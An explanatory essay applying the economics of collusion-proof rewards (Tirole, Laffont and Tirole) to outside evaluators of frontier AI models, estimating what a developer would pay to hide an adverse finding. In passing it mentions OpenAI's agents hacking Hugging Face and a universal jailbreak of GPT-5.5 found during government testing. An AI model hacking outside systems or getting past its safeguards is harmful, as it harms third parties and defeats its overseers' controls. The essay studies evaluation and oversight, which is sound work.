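# Collusion-proof rewards for AI evaluators when a model release is worth billions

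## Developer, evaluator and public: how silence could be bought

A collusion-proof reward is extra pay that an inspector earns by reporting bad news, set high enough that no bribe for hiding the news is worth taking. The economist Jean Tirole gave the idea its standard form in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), a study of organisations with three layers: an owner who sets the rules, a worker, and a supervisor in between who sees things the owner can't. The supervisor and the worker may both gain from a private deal at the owner's expense. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor enough for honest reports.

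Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has the same three layers. The *developer* is a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds a model and gains from releasing it. The *evaluator* is the person or organisation that tests the model and reports on it. The *principal*, which is a regulator, a government, or the public it acts for, wants the truth and sets the rules and the pay. The principal mostly can't do the testing itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise. The principal therefore depends on the evaluator. But a release may be worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to the developer, which gains if the evaluator's bad news stays hidden.

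### One finding, two possible reports

Suppose an evaluator has a week to test an unreleased model. Its testers pose as amateurs who want to make a dangerous pathogen, and the model gives them instructions that a specialist confirms would work. This is an *adverse finding*, meaning evidence that a model is dangerous enough to delay, restrict or stop its release. The evaluator can give the transcripts to the regulator or report that the tests showed nothing.

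The transcripts are *hard evidence*, meaning that others can check them once they see them. The holder can hide such evidence but can't invent it. A regulator with access to the same version of the model can ask it the same questions and see whether it gives similar answers. Real transcripts fall slightly short of this definition, because a model may answer differently from one run to the next and the developer may have changed it in the meantime. Still, a finding is far easier to check than the absence of one. If an evaluator reports finding nothing, the model could be harmless, the tests could be poor, or the evaluator could be hiding transcripts, and the regulator can't tell which.

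The theory assumes hard evidence, which an evaluator can conceal but not fabricate, so concealment is the only lie a developer could buy. This also means that a reward for bad news doesn't pay for false alarms, and that an evaluator can't extort a developer by threatening to report something made up. Both protections weaken when a finding rests on judgement, for instance about how much a model would help a novice. This is already a concern in practice. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a September 2026 critique of Anthropic's risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, faulted the assessment for relying largely on subjective evidence and Anthropic for disclosing no independent outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

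In an invented example of the simple case, hiding the transcripts saves the developer $500 million, and the evaluator would earn a $50,000 bonus for handing them over. Any payment worth more than $50,000 to the evaluator and costing the developer less than $500 million leaves both of them better off. The regulator loses by it but has no part in the negotiation. Such a payment is a *side payment*, which means anything of value that the developer gives the evaluator for silence. The developer gets *paid silence* in return.

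### Why the payment is rarely cash

Cash is a poor way to buy an evaluator's silence. Transfers leave bank records, a small non-profit would have to explain the income, and neither side could go to court if the other broke the bargain. Tirole took a broad view of what the supervisor could receive in such a bargain, and people inside organisations usually trade favours. An AI developer can do an evaluator many favours, and it already does most of them openly and for legitimate reasons.

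The most familiar way to buy an evaluator's silence is with future work. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company whose collapse also brought down its auditor Arthur Andersen, paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so Andersen stood to lose much more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. AI has a possible parallel. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (one whose staff work inside the developer). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund that work directly. It also runs a business group jointly with Accenture, as part of a partnership that the pair made public in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they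 assess.

For the non-profits, access probably matters more than fees. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent evaluation non-profit, says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of some of their computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that the free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The influence of job prospects is harder to trace, because a tester may hope for a post at a developer without anyone ever mentioning one. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers.

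The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internals of models, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is also one of four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026. The refused offer bought nothing, but it gives some idea of how much a developer could offer an evaluator in a transaction that nobody would find odd.

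None of these things is in itself a side payment, but each would become one if the evaluator received or kept it on the understanding that a finding would stay hidden. Because this understanding can go unspoken, it is hard to prove, but it is also unreliable. An unspoken promise of a future contract is worth less to the evaluator than the same sum in hand, so a dollar the developer spends on silence usually gives the evaluator less than a dollar of value.

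### Silence that nobody bought

Even without a side payment, an evaluator may report nothing because testing is hard and testers get little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Brundage and colleagues list other problems: software bugs that show up only after hours of testing, tight query limits, and developers who update the model halfway through. The worst behaviour a tester elicits is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

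An evaluator may also not look very hard. This is a separate economic problem from bribery, because an evaluator who hasn't looked hard has no findings to conceal. A bonus for findings could help even if it were far too small to outbid a developer trying to buy silence.

Pressure is the closest thing to paid silence. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. A milder AI case followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after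 feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that, in drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Reuters does not report that anyone offered them a benefit in return.

The difference between a bribe and a threat is not always clear. An evaluator that softens a report to keep its access is keeping something of value, even if no one made an offer. The distinction hardly affects how large the reward must be, because the reward has to outweigh whatever the evaluator would lose by reporting, whether that is a benefit it already has or one it was promised. The distinction matters more for blame and remedies. A law against retaliation helps an evaluator under threat but does not prevent a generous offer.

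### How release testing works in late 2026

Release testing fits the three-party picture only loosely, mostly because the principal is so weak.

By May 2026 the five major US developers had all agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, access to models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency would administer (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's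 AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). All of this is voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the other government body with a record of testing models before release, and it too can examine only what it is given. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

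The private evaluators are mostly small non-profits with a speciality: Apollo Research on deception, SecureBio on biology, METR on autonomous work, and Transluce on looking inside models. The developer chooses among them, and according to NPR, no law requires it to choose any. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified assessors, but Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary and that Meta, for one, had not signed by January 2026.

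The contract between developer and evaluator determines who sees the results, and outsiders usually can't see the contract. OpenAI is an exception, having published excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Its terms require evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, which in a simple case would cover the transcripts. OpenAI also offers its evaluators money or free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the results. That promise rules out a bonus for silence, but it also rules out a bonus for reporting bad news, so a collusion-proof reward would have to come from someone else.

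Terms had begun to loosen by October, when Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings. Anthropic kept only a right to make narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. SecureBio, which Anthropic placed in a lower tier of access, still needed approval to publish.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. An adverse report triggers nothing automatically. The developer may add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone the release, all without the evaluator confirming that the fix works. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a user past the model's safeguards. The finding became public, and OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the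 final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

Governments can act more bluntly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone.

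A developer that can refuse permission to publish does not need to buy an evaluator's silence, because the contract already provides it. Side payments start to matter once the evaluator can report over the developer's objection and the developer can lose its release as a result. METR's new terms partly meet the first condition, and the June directive shows that a release can be lost. The mandatory, binding evaluations that some reformers want would meet both conditions and so raise the amount a developer would pay for silence.

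None of the accounts above (Reuters on the contract talks, NPR on conflicts of interest, and Brundage and colleagues on independence) describes an evaluator who took a payment to hide a finding about a frontier model. They describe evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill and fights over redaction. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If they are right, that would be pressure on staff, not payment to an evaluator. The lack of cases in these accounts is only weak reassurance, because a successful deal would leave a report that the tests found nothing.

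### The argument against relying on rewards

Many evaluators would refuse any offer, but a regulator can't tell from outside which ones. The economic analysis therefore assumes an evaluator who takes the best offer. The case below against relying on rewards alone rests on that assumption.

1. To keep the evaluator honest, the reward for reporting an adverse finding must be worth at least as much to the evaluator as the side payment on offer for hiding it.
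2. The side payment can be as large as the *stake*, the difference to the developer between the finding being public and being hidden, because anything less still leaves the developer ahead.
3. For a frontier model the stake is very large.
4. Nobody can or will pay an evaluator a reward of that size.
5. So deterrence must come from something other than the reward.

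## The reward that makes silence unprofitable

The first premise compares what an evaluator earns by reporting with what it could earn by keeping quiet. The formula comes from Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published as a journal article in 1991. Laffont and Tirole wanted to explain how industries capture the agencies that regulate them, so they put Tirole's three layers into a political setting, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor, and a monopoly as the agent. Congress covers the monopoly's costs and pays it something on top, but doesn't know how low those costs could be. The agency sometimes gets hard evidence of this, which it can show Congress or hide.

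### A flat wage works until someone offers a bribe

Laffont and Tirole conclude that if the monopoly has no way to pass anything of value to the agency, Congress should pay the agency a flat wage, the same whatever it reports and just high enough that it will do the job. Lying would gain the agency nothing, so it tells the truth, and Congress learns everything the agency knows for no more than the wage. The wage doesn't need to reward effort, because in this model the chance of finding evidence depends only on the investigation budget. OpenAI's promise that its payments to evaluators never depend on results creates a similar flat wage, except that the developer pays it.

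Under a flat wage, an evaluator loses nothing by hiding a finding, so a developer can buy its silence with almost any favour. Suppose silence is worth 100 to the developer and half of whatever it spends on the favour is wasted. If it spends 2, the evaluator gains 1 and the developer is still 98 ahead. Doubling the wage wouldn't help, because the evaluator would collect it either way. The evaluator has something to lose only if it is paid more for reporting than for staying silent.

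### How big the difference has to be

Call the pay for reporting the adverse finding s₁ and the pay for reporting nothing s₀. An evaluator that hides the finding loses s₁ − s₀, and the developer has to make up that loss. This costs the developer more than the evaluator receives, because secret payments are wasteful. Laffont and Tirole write the cost of delivering one dollar of value as 1 + λ dollars, where λ (lambda) is the waste. Full compensation therefore costs (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀). The developer won't pay that if it is at least as large as the stake, which gives their condition:

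(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ stake

The same condition is easier to use with three short names. R is the reward, s₁ − s₀. Δ (delta) is the stake. The transfer efficiency k is 1/(1 + λ), the value that reaches the evaluator from each dollar the developer spends. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives:

R ≥ kΔ

The smallest reward that works is R = kΔ, and Laffont and Tirole's Congress pays exactly that, because the money comes from taxpayers.

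Congress creates this gap by adding a reward rather than cutting the pay for silence, because an agency that really found nothing also has to report nothing, and it would quit if that paid less than it could earn elsewhere. So the agency gets its ordinary wage when it reports nothing or proves that the monopoly's costs are high (which doesn't hurt the monopoly), and its ordinary wage plus kΔ when it proves that they are low. An evaluator would likewise earn the reward only for adverse findings.

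If the stake is 100 and k is 0.5, the reward must be at least 50. The table compares a reward that is too small with one that is large enough.

| | Reward of 40 | Reward of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator gains by reporting | 40 | 60 |
| Developer must spend to match that | 80 | 120 |
| Developer gains from silence | 100 | 100 |
| Developer's net result if it matches the reward | +20 | −20 |

With a reward of 40, the developer might spend 90. The evaluator would then receive 45, which is 5 more than it would earn by reporting, and the developer would gain 10. Both sides gain from any spending between 80 and 100, and their bargaining skill affects only how they divide the gain. With a reward of 60, even if the developer spent its whole stake, the evaluator would receive 50, which is 10 less than the reward. At exactly 50, neither side gains from a deal and by assumption they don't make one,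 but a cautious principal would pay slightly more.

The reward in this example is only half of what the developer stands to lose. That discount comes entirely from k.

### What goes to waste in a secret payment

Laffont and Tirole give three reasons why a dollar spent on influence is worth less than a dollar to the official who receives it. A bribe exposes both sides to legal sanctions. Favours in kind, such as dinners, are worth less to the official than the money spent on them. The official may also care about public service and dislike doing a company's bidding. All three reasons apply to AI evaluators, and the third is probably especially strong, since many people choose this work because they worry about what the models could do.

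The paper gives no value for the firm's λ, and the 0.5 above is only a convenient figure. Also, k may not always be well below 1. Laffont and Tirole mention that an industry can please an agency by not criticising it in public, which costs the industry almost nothing. Free computing power and early access to models could work the same way, because a small non-profit may value them at far more than they cost the developer to provide, so k could be above 1 for these favours. But a developer can't deliver $500 million of value to a team of thirty in free model access, so a very large side payment would have to take some cruder form, and k would fall as the payment grew.

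The formula uses the same k for stakes of every size. Laffont and Tirole say that most of their results still hold in a more general version, in which the amount that can reach the agency rises with the stake and falls with the cost of transfers. They also mention fixed costs, which would make small deals not worth arranging. For a stake as large as a model release, the proportional formula probably overstates the reward, but estimating by how much would require knowing how the money would be transferred.

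### The supervisor as advocate

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* sorts the possible situations into four *states of nature*, each a combination of what is true and what the supervisor can prove. Laffont and Tirole use the same four, and each has a rough counterpart in model testing.

| State | Regulated monopoly | Model evaluation | Would the firm pay to hide the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
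| 1 | Low costs, agency has proof | Dangerous model, evaluator has transcripts | Yes |
| 2 | Low costs, agency found nothing | Dangerous model, tests missed it | There is no evidence to hide |
| 3 | High costs, agency found nothing | Safe model, tests found nothing | There is no evidence to hide |
| 4 | High costs, agency has proof | Safe model, evaluator can prove it | No |

A supervisor whose reward is too small reports its evidence in state 4 and hides it in state 1, so the principal sees only evidence that favours the agent. Tirole described such a supervisor as the agent's advocate.

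State 4 hardly exists in AI because tests can rarely prove that a model is safe. A captured evaluator would have little favourable proof to offer, so its reports would look like those from states 2 and 3. The reward therefore has to separate state 1 from those two.

### Why tolerating bribes doesn't save money

Under Tirole's *equivalence principle*, which other economists call the collusion-proofness principle, putting up with some bribery is no cheaper than outbidding it. For any scheme under which the supervisor and the agent strike a deal, the principal can find another that is at least as good and leaves them no reason to strike one.

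The example above shows why. Under the reward of 40, the developer spent 90, the evaluator received 45, and 45 went to waste. The principal could produce the same incomes openly by letting the developer release the model after an adverse report, charging it 90 for permission, and paying the evaluator 45 for the report. The developer would still keep 10 and the evaluator would still have 45. Hiding the finding would save the developer 90, but compensating the evaluator for the lost 45 would also cost 90, so they would gain nothing from a deal. The principal would have the 45 that used to go to waste, and it would also know that the model is dangerous, so it could choose something better than a paid release.

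Laffont and Tirole's proof is more general. They list the conditions that any outcome must satisfy, whatever contracts the parties sign, and find the best outcome that meets them all. That outcome involves no bribes, and they show that a scheme without bribes can achieve it. One of the conditions depends on the evidence being hard, which means that the agency can hide proof but can't fake it. When the agency has proof, it and the monopoly can therefore still tell Congress whatever they would have said if the agency had found nothing.

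Several of the assumptions behind this result may not hold for AI. The example lets the principal charge the developer 90. Laffont and Tirole's Congress can do the equivalent because it sets the monopoly's income and can lower that income by whatever the monopoly would have spent on bribes. An AI regulator doesn't set OpenAI's income. Unless it can levy money from developers, it has to fund the reward from another source, and then tolerating some side payments could be cheaper. Laffont and Tirole similarly write that if an outside interest group could raise money more cheaply than the government could through taxes, it might be best to let that group's bribes reward the agency.

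Hard evidence is another assumption. Laffont and Tirole give an example with *soft* information, meaning information that nobody can prove. A monopoly knows which of two groups of customers is cheaper to serve, and the more expensive group would pay it to lie to get the lower price. Congress can sometimes do better by letting the cheaper group pay for the truth, because those customers know the right answer and can make payment depend on it, while Congress can base payment only on the answer it hears. Economists disagree about how much soft information matters. According to the literature summary in Angelucci and Russo's *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (2012), Tirole argued in 1986 that a supervisor's reports are useless if nobody can verify them. Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) found a way for the principal to do as well with soft information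 as with hard. Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* tested how sensitive Baliga's result is to its assumptions and found that a supervisor's career concerns may make collusion worse. This matters for AI evaluation because testers may hope to work for the companies they test.

The principle also assumes that all supervisors can be bribed. Açıkgöz's master's thesis, *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard* (2018), describes a model by the economists Kofman and Lawarrée in which some auditors are honest and the principal can't tell which. Preventing collusion may then be inefficient, because the principal also rewards honest auditors for what they would have done anyway.

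Models of this kind treat a secret deal as binding. Açıkgöz points out that they leave out how the parties enforce it, and that in practice enforcement would depend on repeated dealings. If an evaluator can't count on the developer to keep its word, the side payment is worth less to the evaluator, so kΔ overstates the reward the principal needs.

### Deals made before the tests

The formula also assumes that the two sides bargain after the evaluator has found something. They could instead agree beforehand that the evaluator won't look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring.

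A little arithmetic shows how the condition changes. Let π be the finding rate, the chance that an evaluation yields an adverse finding, and let c be what the evaluator saves by not testing properly. Suppose that neither side knows in advance what the tests would find. By agreeing not to look, the evaluator gives up an expected reward of πR but saves c. The developer avoids an expected loss of πΔ, so it can deliver at most kπΔ in value. The deal is unprofitable only if πR is at least kπΔ + c, which means:

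R ≥ kΔ + c/π

With a stake of 100, a k of 0.5 and testing costs of 1, the reward has to rise from 50 to 60 to block deals made before the inspection if the finding rate is 10%, but only to 52 if it is 50%. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's result that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information at a low cost. In Açıkgöz's model of employee effort, blocking these deals doubles the principal's expected cost in some cases, and a contract that prevents deals after the inspection doesn't automatically prevent deals before it.

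Frontier testing is more like the case where searching is expensive, since a serious search for dangerous behaviour takes weeks and often finds nothing. Not searching is also safer for the evaluator than hiding transcripts, because it produces no transcripts.

### A stake that comes from the market

In most of Laffont and Tirole's paper, Congress can't do without the monopoly's output, so the monopoly stays in business whatever the agency reports. If the agency proves that the monopoly's costs are low, the monopoly loses only its *information rent*, the profit a firm makes because the regulator knows less than it does. Congress sets a cost target that a high-cost firm can meet only with a lot of effort, and pays for that effort. A low-cost firm meets the same target more easily and keeps the difference. Congress can shrink this rent by setting an easier target, which is the paper's main advice.

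An AI developer earns most of its money from customers, and an adverse finding can cost it much more than such a rent. If the finding means two more weeks of work on safeguards, the developer loses the value of those two weeks. If it stops the release, the developer loses everything the release would have earned, minus what it could earn by using its staff and computers for something else.

The condition on the reward still holds when the stake is not an information rent, because the developer's willingness to pay depends only on how much better off it is with the finding hidden. But an AI regulator has less control over the stake than Congress, which writes the monopoly's contract and can choose the size of the rent. The AI regulator mostly has to accept the market for models as it is.

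### Is a dangerous capability more like effort or a fixed trait?

A result by the economist Anke Kessler seems to undercut the worry about cost. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000), she studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort, and found that if the evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra, whatever penalty the principal can impose on the agent. An earlier version, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (1997), reports that with precise enough monitoring the principal can do as well as if it could see the agent's effort directly, even when neither the supervisor nor the agent has much money to lose.

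The probabilities in Angelucci and Russo's similar model help to explain why. If the agent works hard, evidence of shirking never turns up, so the principal can promise the supervisor an enormous reward for it. The agent realises that he can't buy the supervisor's silence, so he works hard, and the principal never has to pay the reward, whether it is 50 or 500.

The monopoly in Laffont and Tirole's model can't respond in this way, because its costs are given. Some monopolies will have low costs whatever reward Congress promises the agency. The agency will sometimes prove that a monopoly's costs are low, and Congress must pay the reward each time. If the reward is 50 and the agency finds proof in 10% of inspections, Congress pays an average of 5 per inspection.

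Kessler's *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000 working paper) concludes that a principal does better to monitor an agent's action than to test for "an unknown ability or technology parameter". A dangerous-capability evaluation can fairly be described as a test for an unknown ability. By the time an evaluator receives the model, the developer has finished most of the training. The model either can or can't guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer may not know which, and no reward will change the answer during the week of testing.

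Over a longer period the developer has more influence. It chooses the training data, the safeguards, the amount of in-house testing, and when to submit the model. If it expects an evaluator it can't bribe, it has a reason to look for the problem first and fix it, or to hold the model back. A credible reward should therefore lower the finding rate. In Kessler's model the rate falls to zero, but in practice it can't, because careful developers still miss things, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

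A dangerous capability is therefore somewhere in between, and Kessler's result implies a lower expected cost, perhaps much lower. If the prospect of honest evaluation cut the finding rate from 10% to 2%, the expected cost of a reward of 50 would fall from 5 to 1. But the reward itself would still have to be 50, and the evaluator has to believe that the principal would pay it, so the principal needs access to the money even if it rarely spends any. An evaluator that almost never earns the reward also gains little by searching hard, so the principal would have to pay properly for the testing as well.

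A regulator could move closer to Kessler's case by having evaluators check what the developer did, such as whether it ran the tests it promised or left the safeguards switched on. Açıkgöz similarly finds that when monitoring effort costs the same as monitoring output and works equally well, a supervisor should assess an employee's effort, because output depends partly on luck. This only partly solves the problem for AI, because a developer can follow every procedure and still build a model that helps people make weapons, and the public needs to know about that risk whether or not anyone was careless.

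### When the regulator can shut the firm down

Section 6 of Laffont and Tirole's paper comes closest to a release decision. There they drop the assumption that Congress needs the monopoly's output and let Congress close a high-cost firm.

This makes bribery pointless in their basic model. Otherwise, a low-cost monopoly could profit by pretending that its costs were high. If Congress closes every high-cost firm, a low-cost firm that pretends will be closed too, so it has no rent to protect and nothing to gain from the agency's silence. Congress doesn't need the agency, because only a low-cost firm will accept its terms. With more than two levels of cost, the agency becomes useful again for telling apart the firms that stay open. The drawback of closing high-cost firms is that their output is lost.

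The power to block a release doesn't give a regulator the same advantage. The monopoly wants to look worse than it is, so closing bad firms removes its reason to lie. An AI developer wants its model to look safer than it is, and blocking dangerous models gives the developer its reason to lie.

To get Laffont and Tirole's effect, the regulator would have to block every release unless someone proved that the model was safe, even when the evaluator reported finding nothing. The developer would then gain nothing from an evaluator hiding a finding, so the evaluator would need no reward for reporting it. But the regulator would also block every harmless model whose safety nobody could prove, which at present could be nearly all of them. The developer would also have a reason to buy a favourable report, which the evaluator could invent because it would rest largely on judgement.

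One of their conclusions does seem to carry over. The cheaper it is for interest groups to pay the agency, the better the shutdown policy compares with keeping the firm open and paying the agency to be honest. A regulator that believed its evaluators were easy to bribe would have a similar reason to block releases by default, provided it trusted whoever certified the exceptions.

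## What a developer stands to lose from an adverse finding

The smallest reward that prevents collusion is kΔ, so the cost of honest reporting depends mostly on Δ, the developer's stake. The stake is the most a developer would pay for silence (Premise 2), and it is very large for a frontier model (Premise 3).

The developer's stake is its expected payoff if the evaluator hides the finding and the developer releases the model as planned, minus its expected payoff if the evaluator reports the finding. Both payoffs are expected values because the developer would have to decide on a side payment before knowing how the regulator would react or whether somebody else would later find the same problem.

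Premise 2 holds only if the developer has the money, and Anthropic does. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

The definition treats a company as a single person. Executives who arranged a bribe would risk prosecution, while most of the gain would go to shareholders, so they might offer far less than the full stake. A consulting contract or a takeover offer carries less personal risk for executives, because approving these is part of their job.

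### Revenue, valuation and training costs

A developer's stake in a finding about one model is smaller than its total revenue, because it can keep selling its other models. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). When the Commerce Department's June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An unprofitable developer can also have a large stake. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A blocked release would increase such a loss, and the stake would be the amount of the increase.

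Company valuations are an even worse measure of the stake, because they cover everything that investors expect a company to earn for many years, and only the part that a report would wipe out belongs in the stake. They can also fall for reasons unrelated to a dangerous model. In October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

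A developer's loss from an adverse finding does not include what it has already spent on training the model. A developer that has spent $1 billion on training has spent it whether or not the model goes on sale, so the finding doesn't change that amount. Training costs would count only if the finding forced the developer to train again.

### What a report can lead to

Extra safeguards are usually the cheapest consequence of an adverse finding. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the customer still gets an answer. Safeguards also require staff. In the month before launch, Anthropic had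 doubled the number of people working on them by moving researchers and engineers from other teams.

Some safeguards put customers off. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it acknowledged in June that this had real costs with customers. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), a Financial Times story, reports that the chief economist of the payments company Ramp also thinks data retention has held back Fable's adoption. Hammond attributes the retention rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic had described the policy as its own.

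A developer may instead have to restrict access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic sells Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, only to about 50 vetted partners in a cyber-defence programme. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too. A developer that restricts access loses the mass market but keeps the customers who probably value the strongest features most.

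If a release is delayed but the next model still arrives on schedule, the developer never recovers the missed sales, because the delayed model has less time on the market. Cancellation costs the developer everything the new model would have earned beyond what older models would still earn.

### Working out an estimate

Any estimate starts with revenue, and the reported figures for OpenAI conflict. The highest is close to $70 billion a year, which Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report from late September, attributed to unnamed sources. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, a figure from one unnamed person. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August combined. That is a pace of about $25 billion a year for those two months, but Hammond reported in August that the pace was already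 above $40 billion. Mills's figure is for recurring revenue, which may be a different measure. The newest figure, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), is about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier. EconoTimes doesn't name a source either.

Anthropic's figures are more certain. It reported revenue of $11.6 billion for the June quarter in its stock-market filing, and the $17 billion for the following quarter works out to $68 billion a year. So $70 billion is now a fair round number for Anthropic's yearly pace but too high for OpenAI's. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so comparisons are rough.

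Suppose a month's delay costs the developer 5% of that month's revenue. At $70 billion in annual revenue, that is about $290 million. At OpenAI's $50 billion, it would be about $210 million.

Spending on Fable 5 offers some support for the 5%. Hammond reports that in Ramp's spending data from 70,000 companies, Fable made up about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools more than two months after its release. Fable costs twice as much as Opus 4.8. If its users would otherwise have done the same work on Opus 4.8, Anthropic would have received half of that 11% anyway, and a delay would cost it the other half, or about 5.5% of revenue.

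Fable sold slowly, but GPT-5.6 was more popular. By late August, OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% since the start of July, to just over $40 billion, and Hammond's sources credited the new model with improving the company's performance. The increase is about $10 billion a year, or a quarter of the new total. GPT-5.6 can't have caused all of it, so it is reasonable to assume that a successful flagship adds 15% to its developer's revenue.

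The table uses monthly revenue of $5.8 billion throughout. The percentages for stricter filters and restricted access are guesses.

| Consequence of the report | Share of revenue lost | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filters | 0.5% | 6 months | $170 million |
| Delay | 5% | 1 month | $290 million |
| Vetted customers only | 4% | 3 months | $700 million |
| Cancellation of a slow seller | 5% | 6 months | $1.7 billion |
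| Cancellation of a successful flagship | 15% | 6 months | $5.2 billion |

A month's delay costs a developer about $300 million, and a cancelled flagship might cost $5 billion. Six months is a guess at how long a model stays on top. It may be too long, because companies were spending more on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than on Fable within a month of Opus 5's launch.

All of these are losses of revenue, not profit. If running the model used up half of the extra revenue, the lost profit would be half the lost revenue, provided the developer could put the spare computers to other use. It may not be able to, because developers commit to computing capacity years ahead. The newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

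### What makes silence worth less

The table shows what a report would cost. Silence has costs too, and the developer has to subtract them:

stake = loss if reported − (chance the danger surfaces anyway × loss if it does) − expected bill for any harm

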